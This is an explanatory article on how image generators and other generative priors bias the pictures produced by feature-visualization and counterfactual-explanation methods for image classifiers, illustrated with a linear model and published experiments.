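# How image generators and other generative priors shape what interpretability methods report

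## Why do explanation methods borrow an image generator?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture as input and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "panda" or "school bus". It learns to do this from labelled examples, without anyone writing down the rules it applies. Interpretability research tries to recover those rules, or at least to show which features of an image matter to the network's output. Some of the best-known methods produce a picture, either an image that strongly activates one part of the network or a photograph edited until the network changes its label. To make these pictures look real, researchers often use an image generator, a second network trained on photographs to produce realistic images. The result then depends on both networks, even though the aim is to explain only the first, the target classifier. The generator contributes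 a generative prior, a bias toward some pictures over others that comes from its own training.

### Classifiers, activations and gradients

A computer represents a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. A classifier passes this list through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron combines the numbers it receives into one output number, its activation. The last layer has one neuron per class, and its activation is the score for that class. Much of the research in this area uses networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

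Suppose someone brightens a single pixel very slightly. How much does the "panda" score rise or fall? The gradient of the score with respect to the input is the list of answers to that question, one for each of the 150,528 numbers. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, put it as an approximation: close to a given image $I_0$, the score of class $c$ behaves almost like a weighted sum of pixel values,

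$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b,$$

where $w$ is the gradient at $I_0$. Large entries in $w$ mark the pixels where the smallest change has the largest effect. Training a network uses gradients too, but training holds the images fixed and adjusts the network's weights (its internal settings). Simonyan and colleagues held the weights fixed and adjusted the image.

### Two ways to explain with a picture

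Feature visualization means synthesizing an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron or class output. Take the "bell pepper" output of a classifier and ask which picture drives it highest. One hopes to see a pepper, and would learn something if a chopping board turned up as well. The idea has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for edges at a particular angle. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, give the artificial version as a single repeated step:

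$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

Here $x_t$ is the current image, $a$ is the activation of the chosen neuron and $\epsilon$ is a small step size. The method starts from random pixels, then repeatedly computes the gradient and adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation.

One could also search real photographs for those that activate the neuron most, but real photographs contain many things at once. If a neuron responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, we can't tell from that photograph alone whether it is responding to the bird or the branch. A synthesized image can, in principle, show the bird without the branch.

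A counterfactual explanation starts from one particular input and asks what would have had to be different. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, use the example of a refused loan: the applicant earned £30,000, and with an income of £45,000 would have got the money. They search for such an answer by solving

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x').$$

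The first term penalizes an altered input $x'$ whose output $f(x')$ differs from the desired output $y'$, and the second penalizes distance from the original $x$. In practice, $\lambda$ is increased until $f(x')$ is close enough to $y'$. For an image classifier, $x'$ is an edited picture that it assigns to a different class. For example, medical researchers turn a scan that shows disease into a healthy version of the same scan, so that the difference between the two marks the affected region.

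### What happens when the pixels are free

Both methods search over inputs, and an unrestricted search tends to produce inputs that could not be real. This happens even with three variables. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam score, then asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.9 and −1.0. When they forced race to take a permitted value, the search returned absurd grade-point averages instead, including 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. Rescaling the distance between the original and changed inputs by each variable's normal spread brought the grades back into a sensible range. A person can notice such errors in three variables and write a rule against each one, but nobody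 can write down the rules that make 150,528 numbers a photograph.

For images, the search for the nearest input with a different label usually ends at an adversarial example, an input altered almost invisibly to change the classifier's output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that would make the classifier give $x + r$ a chosen label. They got AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, to label a varied set of pictures "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. On handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes roughly one sixteenth as large brought accuracy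 to zero. The problem persists after more than a decade of attempted defences, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates.

Wachter and colleagues point out that an adversarial example meets their definition of a counterfactual because it is close to the original and changes the output. It is useless to a person, though, because they cannot see how it differs from the original.

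Feature visualization fails more spectacularly. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started from a nearly uniform average image and followed the gradient until the classifier's confidence in the target class reached 99.99%, but the resulting images were mostly unrecognizable. Evolutionary search, which mutates images at random and keeps the high scorers, also produced unrecognizable images that the classifier labeled with high confidence. Their leading hypothesis is that a classifier needs to learn only the boundaries between classes, and in a high-dimensional space the region on the "starfish" side of every boundary may be vastly larger than the region that actual starfish photographs occupy. Maximizing the starfish score does not keep the search inside that smaller region.

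Retraining the ImageNet network with the fooling images labelled as a separate class cut the median confidence that evolution could reach from 88.1% to 11.7%. For a digit classifier, fifteen rounds of this retraining made no difference. The networks' layout also contributes to the noise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, trace some of it to layers that skip across or condense the image grid, which create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, though they say the full cause is not understood.

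The fooling images do contain real information about the classifier, but in a form people find very hard to read. In many of them, viewers who knew the label could see something of the target class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball" or orange against blue for "starfish".

### The data manifold

What went wrong is usually described geometrically. Every possible image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. Nearly all of that space is static, as *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) notes. Even the midpoint between two photographs, which is their pixel-by-pixel average, is not a natural image. Realistic pictures occupy a thin, curved region called the data manifold. Inputs inside it are called on-manifold, and inputs outside it, such as coloured noise, are called off-manifold.

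The images in a dataset can be described with far fewer numbers than they have pixels. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) describes a set of 698 pictures of a sculpted face, each with 4,096 pixels. Three numbers, two for the camera position and one for the lighting, are thought to account for all the variation. For ImageNet, *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates that between 26 and 43 numbers would be enough, instead of 150,528 pixel values.

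These estimates are rough. Eight methods gave values from 3.5 to 25.7 for the face pictures. The single smooth surface is also a simplification. Brown (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, found that common image datasets look more like several disconnected pieces with different numbers of dimensions. Even so, a pixel search can move in 150,528 directions, and perhaps a few dozen of them keep a photograph looking like a photograph.

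Wachter and colleagues suggest informally that adversarial examples arise because the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real ones. They conclude that a counterfactual must describe a world that is both possible and close to the actual one, and that the method would need a better description of which images are possible before it could be relied on for image data.

### Generators and latent codes

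*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) defines generative models as networks that learn a probability distribution over data, so that they can produce new examples resembling the training set. Many of them work from a latent code, a fairly short list of numbers that the generator turns into a full image. A small change to the code makes a small change to the image, which usually stays realistic.

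A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into an image, and the discriminator estimates whether an image is real or generated. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Both improve as they train, and ideally the discriminator ends up doing no better than chance. In a GAN trained on handwritten digits, moving in a straight line between two latent codes gradually turns one digit into another. Pope and colleagues used a GAN to check their method for estimating the dimension of a set of images. They let only ten of the 128 numbers in the latent code vary, and their estimate for the resulting images was around ten.

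A variational autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an image into a latent code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that code. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and also keeps the codes close to a simple bell-shaped distribution, so that a code drawn at random decodes to something sensible. The encoder is useful for counterfactuals because one can encode an existing photograph, shift its code and decode the result. However, the decoded images are blurry, because when different images share overlapping codes, the decoder minimizes its error by outputting their average. This blur does not come from the classifier under study.

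Diffusion models, the most recent of these families, make images from noise. A fixed procedure adds a little random noise to a training image at each of many steps until only noise remains, and a network learns to reverse the steps. The network can then turn fresh noise into a new image. The starting noise has as many numbers as the image, so a basic diffusion model has no compact code, although later versions run the process in a smaller latent space. A classifier's gradient can steer the denoising towards a chosen class, a technique called guidance.

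In *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues (2024) explain why counterfactual researchers turned to these models. In a table of incomes and ages, one can check directly whether a proposed change makes sense. Single pixels have no meaning on their own, so checking a change to an image requires a model that has learned the distribution of whole images. With a GAN or an autoencoder, the explanation method searches over latent codes instead of pixels, as Nguyen and other researchers did for feature visualization in 2016. The search can then reach only images that the generator can produce.

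### From no constraint to real photographs

There are less restrictive ways to reduce noise than using a full generator. Olah and colleagues place all of these methods, including generators, on a scale by how strongly they restrict the image. Free optimization is at the weak end, with the results already described.

The method can also discourage high frequencies, meaning abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, by subtracting a penalty from the objective or blurring the image slightly at every step. This reduces noise but also weakens legitimate edges, which are abrupt changes too. Another option is to jitter, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. The changes are modest. For their own pictures, they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rotated it by up to five degrees and rescaled it by up to 5%. Such simple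 measures remain in use. *SALVE* (2025) combines a smoothness penalty, a penalty on large pixel values and random transformations to visualize features inside a network.

Such measures cannot make a picture coherent as a whole, because they match only the local statistics of photographs, as Nguyen and colleagues observe in their survey. An image optimized for "bell pepper" may show shiny green fragments scattered across the frame and no whole pepper. That could mean that the classifier has learned a pepper's skin but not its shape. It could equally be a by-product of adjusting pixels one at a time, since adding another fragment is an easy way to raise the score. The 2014 fooling experiments lend the first reading some support. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the repeated elements from their evolved images, the classifier's confidence often dropped a little, as one would expect if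 it were adding up parts. A generator trained on photographs of whole peppers will tend to produce whole peppers, which improves the picture but doesn't show whether the classifier has learned their shape.

Learned priors, including generators, sit towards the strong end of the scale, and real images from the dataset sit at the very end. According to Olah and colleagues, weak constraints avoid misleading correlations but produce images that have less to do with how the network behaves in real use. Strong constraints make the images realistic but risk showing things that merely accompany the cause, like the branch under the bird. In terms now common in the field, this is a tradeoff between a plausible explanation, which looks like real data of the class in question, and a faithful one, which reflects what the target classifier has learned and uses. A generator can inherit the dataset's correlations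 along with its realism. Olah and colleagues note that, with a strong enough model, optimizing under a learned prior comes to resemble searching the dataset itself.

They say that learned priors produce the most photorealistic visualizations, but warn that it may be unclear which parts of the picture came from the model and which from the prior. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the warning in 2019 and added that a feature might come from both. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) still describes the two contributions as hard to tell apart.

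## How can a generator's habits enter an explanation?

Feature visualization and counterfactual search both look for the image that does best on some formula. When a generator takes part, the formula has a term for each network:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big[\, \eta \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x) \,\big]$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the target classifier assigns to the wanted class $y$, $p(x)$ is the probability of the image under the generator, and $\eta$ is the weight on the classifier's term. Counterfactual methods usually also subtract a term for the image's distance from the original photograph, as in Wachter and colleagues' formula.

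Guidance in diffusion models has the same structure. Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, write the direction of a guided denoising step as

$$\nabla_x \log p(x) + \eta \, \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x),$$

which for $\eta = 1$ is Bayes' rule. The first gradient points towards images that are more probable under the diffusion model, and the second towards images with a higher class score. The best image lies where the two cancel, so replacing either network moves it. Take a classifier that recognizes dogs by their ears and nothing else. Its gradient is zero for the tail, the grass and the light, and the generator alone determines what those look like in the finished picture.

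*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) describes this as explaining one black box with another. It adds that any change could come from either network or from artifacts of the search itself.

Searches over latent codes often have no explicit $\log p(x)$ term. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes the plain version: encode the photograph as a latent code $z$, then repeat

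$$z \leftarrow z + \eta \, \nabla_z f(G(z))$$

until the classifier's output $f$ reaches the desired value (here $\eta$ is a step size). The prior is still present, inside the generator $G$. Besides limiting which images the search can reach, it determines how far the image moves when the code moves a little. That effect is easy to overlook, but a small linear model shows exactly what it does.

### A linear model of the problem

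Suppose an image consists of a few features listed in a vector $x$. The target classifier's score is $w^T x$, and the generator produces $x = Lz$ for some fixed matrix $L$. If the entries of $z$ are independent with variance 1, the generated images have covariance $\Sigma = LL^T$. The diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ are the variances of the features, and the other entries are the covariances between them.

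We want the smallest change $\delta z$ to the latent code that raises the score by $c$, so we minimize $\|\delta z\|^2$ subject to $w^T L\, \delta z = c$. The shortest vector that satisfies a single linear equation points along the equation's coefficients, which here are $L^T w$. Scaling it to meet the constraint gives $\delta z = c\, L^T w / (w^T \Sigma w)$, and the image therefore changes by

$$\delta x = L\, \delta z = c \, \frac{\Sigma w}{w^T \Sigma w}.$$

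Gradient ascent on the latent code reaches the same point, because its gradient is $L^T w$ at every step. The two-term objective also gives the same direction. With a Gaussian prior, $\log p(x)$ is $-\tfrac{1}{2} x^T \Sigma^{-1} x$ plus a constant, and if the score $w^T x$ replaces the classifier's term, the optimum is $x^* = \eta\, \Sigma w$. Both methods give an answer that combines $\Sigma$, which comes from the generator, with $w$, which comes from the classifier. Searching over the features directly, the equivalent of searching over pixels, gives $c\, w / (w^T w)$, which doesn't depend on $\Sigma$.

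A made-up example shows the effect of the extra factor. Let the first feature be how grey a person's hair is and the second how wrinkled their skin is, both with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.8. The classifier scores "old" from hair alone, so $w = (1, 0)$, and we want to raise its score by $c = 2$. The direct search returns the change $(2, 0)$, which makes the hair greyer and leaves the skin the same. The latent search returns $(2, 1.6)$, which also adds wrinkles. Someone comparing this second result with the original face would conclude that wrinkles matter to the classifier nearly as much as grey hair does, even though their weight is zero.

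A generator can just as easily cause the opposite error, nearly removing from the explanation a feature that the classifier uses. Suppose the classifier weights two uncorrelated features equally, $w = (1, 1)$, and their variances are 1 and 0.01. The second feature could be a hospital's stamp in the corner of one scan in a hundred, since a mark that appears that often has a variance of about 0.01. For $c = 2$, the direct search returns $(1, 1)$, while the latent search returns about $(1.98, 0.02)$, which almost leaves out the stamp.

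Whether that second result is wrong depends on the question. Across images like the generator's, the stamp accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the score, so a tiny edit fairly reflects what usually moves the score. But someone auditing a medical classifier for shortcuts wants to know what would happen if this particular scan were stamped, and the tiny edit is a bad answer to that question.

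Penalizing pixel distance as well helps only partly. If we minimize the sum of the squared latent change and the squared feature change, the hair-and-wrinkles edit becomes $(2, 1.18)$, which still changes wrinkles a lot even though they have no weight.

The linear model makes the direct search look better than it would on a real network, because both of its features are meaningful and there is no adversarial noise to find. In a real network, $w$ also has large components along adversarial directions, in which photographs hardly vary. Multiplying by $\Sigma$ shrinks these components, which is the reason for using a generator. But the classifier is also sensitive to the hospital stamp, and the data hardly vary in that direction either, so multiplying by $\Sigma$ shrinks the stamp's component too.

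Kelly and colleagues try to avoid the dilemma by not using a generator. For a scan that the classifier labels healthy, they find a similar scan that it labels diseased and identify a small set of pixels in the diseased scan that is sufficient for that label. They then shift the values in a patch of the healthy scan towards the values of those pixels until its label changes. On brain scans and photographs of skin lesions, their edited images stayed closer to the originals than those produced by generative methods. The edits need not look like disease, because Kelly and colleagues want an auditor to see when a medically meaningless change alters the label.

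### Real generators are curved

Real generators are nonlinear, but they are approximately linear over a small enough step. The matrix $L$ becomes the Jacobian $J$, the table of how much each pixel changes per unit change in each latent number, and a step of size $\lambda$ in the code moves the image by about $\lambda\, J J^T \nabla f$. So $JJ^T$ replaces $\Sigma$, and it varies from image to image.

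Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2022) show in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* that, for normalizing flows, a gradient step in latent space shrinks movement at right angles to the data manifold. Normalizing flows are generators that can run exactly in reverse, from image to code. One example uses CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as hair colour. The researchers started with a face that their classifier classified as "not blond". Following the gradient in pixel space added something like unstructured noise and raised the classifier's confidence in "blond" to about 99%. Following it in latent space reached the same confidence with a visible change to the face.

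*Diffeomorphic Optimization* (Winkler, Leaver Fay and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to diffusion models and their relatives. Gradient descent on the latent code is gradient descent along the data manifold, up to an error that shrinks with the square of the step size. The less the generator's output varies in a direction, the smaller the steps in that direction. The paper uses the method to design proteins, where this is purely an advantage, because a protein designer wants a molecule that could exist and scores well, and doesn't need to know whether the scoring function or the generator produced a particular bend in it. Someone explaining a classifier does need to know whether a change in the image came from the classifier or the generator.

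How much a generator affects the explanation also depends on how it arranges its latent codes. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) points out that generators distort distances and directions, so those in latent space do not match those among the images. The "smallest change" is then the smallest as measured in latent space. In the stamp example, suppose we multiply the second latent number's effect on the output by ten. The generator can still produce exactly the same set of images, but the edit changes from $(1.98, 0.02)$ to $(1, 1)$. Two generators that can produce the same images can therefore give different explanations of the same classifier.

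A latent space can also constrain the search too little. Farid and colleagues first searched directly in the latent space of an autoencoder, the network that compresses images for many diffusion models, and found only imperceptible adversarial changes. Presumably such an autoencoder preserves so much fine detail that it barely restricts the image. The search produced meaningful edits only after they added the diffusion model.

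### The same formula in brain research

Neuroscientists had already used $\Sigma w$ to solve a problem in interpreting linear classifiers. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) addresses the practice of training a linear classifier to distinguish two mental states using brain recordings, then taking large weights as a sign of which brain regions are involved. Suppose channel 1 records the signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and channel 2 records the heartbeat alone. The best classifier subtracts channel 2 from channel 1, with weights $(1, -1)$. Channel 2 gets as much weight as channel 1, even though it contains none of the signal.

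Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal, from an activation pattern, which describes how strongly the signal shows up in each channel. They prove that each filter has exactly one corresponding pattern. For a single weight vector, the pattern is $\Sigma w / (w^T \Sigma w)$. This is the same as the latent edit from the linear model for a score increase of one.

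In another of their examples, the best classifier has weights proportional to $(1, 2)$, although the two mental states differ only in channel 1. The large weight on channel 2 cancels noise that the channels share. With their covariances, $w = (1, 2)$ and $c = 2$, the formulas above give $(0.4, 0.8)$ for the direct search and $(2, 0)$ for the latent search. The latent search therefore omits channel 2 from the explanation, even though it has the larger weight.

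This is the right answer for a neuroscientist. Haufe and colleagues' intended readers include a surgeon deciding where it is safe to cut, who needs to know which channels carry the signal, not how a classifier filters it. The conversion from weights to patterns is still used. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, for example, applies it to models that predict behaviour from brain connectivity. But if the goal is to explain the classifier, channel 2 matters a great deal, because changing it changes the output. A linear generator converts weights to patterns automatically, so the result describes the data even when the question is about the classifier.

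### Correlations in the data and correlations from the generator

The spurious 1.6 units of wrinkling in the first example came from a correlation of 0.8. If real faces have that correlation, even a perfect generator produces the 1.6. Now suppose the generator exaggerates the correlation to 0.95. The edit becomes $(2, 1.9)$. The additional 0.3 comes from the generator alone, so a better generator can remove it, but the 1.6 remains.

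People disagree about whether the 1.6 is a fault, much as they do about Shapley values (scores that divide a prediction among the input features) when the features are correlated. Everyone would call the 0.3 a fault, so it matters how large such distortions are in practice.

A generator's habits can have large effects on its images. Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, trained diffusion models of different depths on CelebA and generated 10,000 images. The training photographs are 58.3% female. The shallowest model produced 59.7% female faces, and the share rose with every added level, reaching 71.2% in the deepest model. A shallow model with about as many parameters as the deepest one produced 59.2%, so the increase seems to come from depth rather than size.

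The same experiment suggests that deeper models replace rare combinations with more common ones. Blond men make up 0.86% of CelebA. Given the same random noise that a shallower model turned into a blond man, deeper models drew a man with darker hair or a blond woman. The evidence is only a few side-by-side pictures, because Hakemi and colleagues estimated that a proper count for such a small group would take millions of samples.

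Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, come closer to the 0.8-versus-0.95 case because they measured how often two attributes occur together. Their training sets tied digits to background colours, or age to gender; for example, 95% of the faces labelled "young" were female. They found that the same trained model can weaken or exaggerate such a link depending on how it is sampled. The link was weaker in the generated images than in the data with weak guidance towards the class label and few denoising steps, and stronger with strong guidance. They also asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, for portraits of a lawyer, varying only the number of steps. The share that fitted the gender stereotype ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%. It kept rising after image quality had levelled off, so a researcher who chooses settings by image quality would not notice the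 change.

Other evidence suggests that the effect of a generator's habits can be small. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained generators that take no class label and use no guidance, then compared how often each attribute appeared in real and generated images. For their diffusion model on CelebA, the average shift was as low as 0.71 percentage points for clear-cut attributes such as eyeglasses, and 3.25 points for attributes that come in degrees, such as smiling. Part of the larger figure comes from the separate network that labels faces as smiling or not. When many faces lie near its cut-off, a slight drift in the images pushes a lot of them across. BigGAN, a GAN, shifted attributes considerably more than the large diffusion model, although their images scored about equally well on a standard quality measure. Zhang and colleagues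 suggest that the cause may be mode collapse, the tendency of GANs to stop producing some kinds of image.

These results are compatible if the distortion depends on the generator and its settings. Gender is one of the clear-cut attributes in Zhang and colleagues' list, and the shallowest model of Hakemi and colleagues was also off by little more than a point for gender. But both groups counted single attributes, which tells us about the variances in $\Sigma$ and little about the correlations that add spurious features to an explanation. The measurements of Roos and colleagues are more relevant to these correlations, and they indicate that the correlations get worse because of guidance, which most diffusion-based counterfactual methods need. None of the three groups ran an explanation method, so the effect on counterfactuals is still an inference.

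Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, traced gender, age and race biases in diffusion models to particular internal features. They could strengthen or weaken a bias by turning those features up or down. The same intervention could in principle change what a counterfactual shows without changing the target classifier.

### Four routes into the picture

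A generator can add features to an explanation, like the wrinkles in the first example. This happens when it changes one attribute whenever it changes another, which is called entanglement, so the edit shows both changes. The effect is hardest to judge when the whole scene changes. In one counterfactual, Farid and colleagues edited a photograph of an alpine landscape until a classifier called it a coral reef. Colour, texture and shapes can all change together in such an edit, and a reader can't tell from the picture alone which of these changes the classifier needed.

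A generator can also leave out features that the classifier uses, such as the hospital stamp. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, design their edits to respect the correlations between features. A generator that respects these correlations may be less likely to produce an unusual combination, such as a beard on a woman's face, even when the classifier would respond to it. A feature can also disappear before the search begins. Latent methods first encode the photograph, and as Dombrowski and colleagues note, an autoencoder loses information unless its training is perfect and its code has exactly as many dimensions as the data manifold. If the encoder drops the stamp, the search starts from an image without it.

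A generator's habits can enter in a third way when the starting image already shows the target class. Many diffusion models accept a class label or a text description and can generate a pit bull without any help from the classifier under study. If the search starts from such an image, the classifier may already give it the target label. In the linear model, the required increase $c$ is then zero, and so is the edit. Yet a viewer who compares the result with the original photograph sees a large difference and takes it for an explanation, even though the generator produced all of it. The generated image is also likely to be stereotyped, since Roos and colleagues observe that strong guidance pulls samples towards the average member of the class.

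The last route is through an additional network used to clean up the classifier's gradient. The raw gradient tends to produce adversarial noise, so some methods filter it with a second classifier, whose own biases can then show in the picture. To avoid this, Farid and colleagues use the diffusion model as the filter. A diffusion model that accepts labels contains an implicit classifier. Subtracting its denoising direction without the label from its direction with the label gives a direction that points towards the class. For each patch of the image, they measure the angle between this direction and the target classifier's gradient, and set the gradient to zero where the angle exceeds a threshold.

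They argue that this keeps outside influences out, because only the target classifier and the unlabelled diffusion model push the image directly. The filter adds nothing, which is an advantage over a second classifier, but it can still remove evidence. If the target classifier relies on a hospital stamp and the diffusion model has never associated stamps with the disease, the two directions will probably diverge in that corner of the scan, and the filter will then delete the evidence an auditor was looking for.

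## Do feature visualizations show the neuron's preferences or the generator's?

Unlike a counterfactual, which keeps some of the original photograph, a feature visualization made with a generator has no original. The generator produces every pixel, and the neuron affects only which latent code the search ends on. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, showed how lifelike the results can be and tried to determine how much of them comes from the generator and how much from the network containing the neuron.

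### Searching the generator's codes

Their main target classifier is CaffeNet, an eight-layer network that differs only slightly from AlexNet. The activations of its fc6 layer, two layers below the class outputs, summarize the whole image. The generator takes a list of fc6 activations as its latent code and returns an image that should produce them. Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained it for an earlier paper to rebuild photographs from their fc6 activations. The rebuilt image had to resemble the original photograph, produce similar activations in CaffeNet, and fool a discriminator like the one in a GAN.

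To visualize a neuron $h$, the method looks for the code

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \; \big[\, \Phi_h(G(y)) - \lambda \|y\| \,\big],$$

where $G(y)$ is the generated image and $\Phi_h$ is the neuron's activation for that image. The search follows the gradient back through both networks and changes only the code. The weight on the penalty for large codes is small, $\lambda = 0.005$. The method also clips every number in the code to between zero and three standard deviations of its usual value, which Nguyen and colleagues estimated from real photographs. They call the clipping a primitive prior of its own and found that it improved the images a lot. They chose the remaining settings by trying random combinations and keeping those that gave the best-looking pictures. How recognizable a picture was had no correlation with how strongly it activated the neuron.

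When CaffeNet is also the network under study, the generator is not independent of it. If the generator inverts fc6 well, feeding $G(y)$ into CaffeNet produces roughly $y$ at that layer, so the neuron's activation is roughly what CaffeNet's last layers would compute from $y$ directly. The search therefore comes close to choosing the best fc6 activations for the class and then generating a realistic image to match.

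### The grass under the lawn mower

Nguyen and colleagues' example of the bird-on-a-branch problem is a lawn mower photographed on grass. They argue that if an image synthesized for the lawn mower neuron contains grass, we can be "more confident the neuron has learned to pay attention to that context".

This would be a fair inference if the search adjusted each pixel freely, since only the neuron's gradient could then have put the grass there. It fails with a generator. Lawn mowers are usually photographed on lawns, so a generator trained on such photographs may draw grass whenever it draws a mower. Wrinkles appeared in the linear model's edit for the same reason, although the classifier gave them no weight.

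The conclusion could still be true, because there is good reason to suspect that classifiers use image backgrounds. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), networks trained only on backgrounds classified ordinary photographs into nine categories with about 40–50% accuracy, against 11% for guessing. Networks trained on whole images also made mistakes when the background belonged to a different class. These results aren't specific to lawn mowers, but they make a grass-sensitive neuron unsurprising.

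Real photographs can answer this question better than a synthesized image. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) shows real images that contain a suspected background feature but not the class object, and four ImageNet classifiers still assign them to the class. For the lawn mower, a similar test would measure how strongly photographs of empty lawns activate the neuron. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) relies on human judgement instead. Workers looked at the five real images that most activated a neuron, along with heatmaps of the relevant regions and exaggerated versions of the same images, and decided whether the highlighted feature belonged to the object or its surroundings. The instructions gave greenery behind a grasshopper as an example of a background feature. The heatmaps reduce ambiguity about which part of a photograph is relevant, but the label still depends on a majority vote about what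 workers think they see.

Another check is to visualize the same neuron with and without the generator. *Visualizing Transfer Learning* (Szabó, Katona and colleagues, 2020) did this for a network that labels attributes of CelebA faces. One image came from StyleGAN2, a GAN that draws photorealistic faces, and the other from the generator-free method of Olah and colleagues. The two often shared distinctive facial features, which suggests those features come from the neuron. But some traits that appeared in run after run, such as the person's gender, could be artifacts of the search. Repeating the search was a weak check against such artifacts because every run started from the generator's average face and differed only in random noise.

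Szabó and colleagues also damaged a neuron by reversing the sign of its largest weights, a few more each time. Past a certain point, the search could no longer move away from the average face. A broken neuron therefore yields a believable portrait, and a viewer can't tell from the portrait that the neuron contributed nothing to it.

### Three altered networks

Nguyen and colleagues designed a control for this problem. They trained three new networks with CaffeNet's layout, each on 2,000 classes. Half were the normal ImageNet classes, and the other half were the same classes with altered images. For the first network they cut each image into quarters and shuffled the quarters, for the second they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the images. They then visualized the class outputs of all three networks with the same generator, which had never trained on altered images.

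The visualizations reproduced the alterations. Those for outputs trained on shuffled images showed cut-up objects, those for outputs trained on swapped colours showed the wrong colours, and those for outputs trained on blurred images showed washed-out detail. Visualizations for normal classes often showed coherent objects in realistic colours. The images could not have differed in this way if they depended only on the generator, so the experiment rules out the most pessimistic view of them.

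The control also shows that information about layout can pass from the classifier to the picture, which is relevant to whether scattered bell pepper fragments reflect the classifier or the search. But the generator affects layout too, since replacing it with generators that invert CaffeNet's earlier layers yielded repeated fragments instead of whole objects for the same class outputs.

The experiment tests whether the generator leaves out features the network uses, not whether it adds features the network ignores. Each network had to distinguish normal robins from altered ones, for example shuffled robins, so the alteration was one of the most useful features it could learn. In the linear model, a feature with such a large weight $w$ would appear in the image unless the generator could hardly vary it. For the grass, we want to know whether a feature with little or no weight can appear anyway.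 Testing this would require a classifier known to ignore grass, such as one trained on lawn mowers pasted onto random backgrounds. If its visualizations still contained lawns, the lawns would come from the generator.

The result also depends on a fairly permissive generator. The paper describes it as close to a generative model but not truly one, because its training didn't control how the codes were distributed. The shuffled pictures show that the prior, in the paper's words, "is not so strong that it always generates beautiful images". A diffusion model trained on hundreds of millions of photographs might well put the quarters back in order, but this experiment doesn't show whether it would.

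Some visualizations show the whole object from a standard viewpoint, while others show a school bus at the edge of the frame or a patch of dog fur. Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the generator caused this difference. They took five classes of the second kind, moved all the training images with standard views into five new classes, and retrained a network on the resulting 1,005 classes. Visualizations for the new classes showed standard views, such as an entire bus with wheels and windows or a terrier on its feet, while those for the original five classes still showed partial or unusual views.

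They also counted how common standard views were in the original training data:

| Visualization usually shows a standard view | Share of standard views in training images | Visualization usually does not | Share of standard views in training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brambling (a bird) | 49% | Cup | 18% |
| Beacon | 39% | Hartebeest | 6% |
| Table lamp | 31% | Irish terrier | 4% |
| Lipstick | 29% | Tabby cat | 3% |
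| Joystick | 19% | School bus | 2% |

The pattern fits their explanation that an odd pose in the picture reflects varied poses in the data. The retraining is stronger evidence than the counts, because the counts cover only ten classes and differ by only one percentage point between the cup and the joystick, which are on opposite sides of the table.

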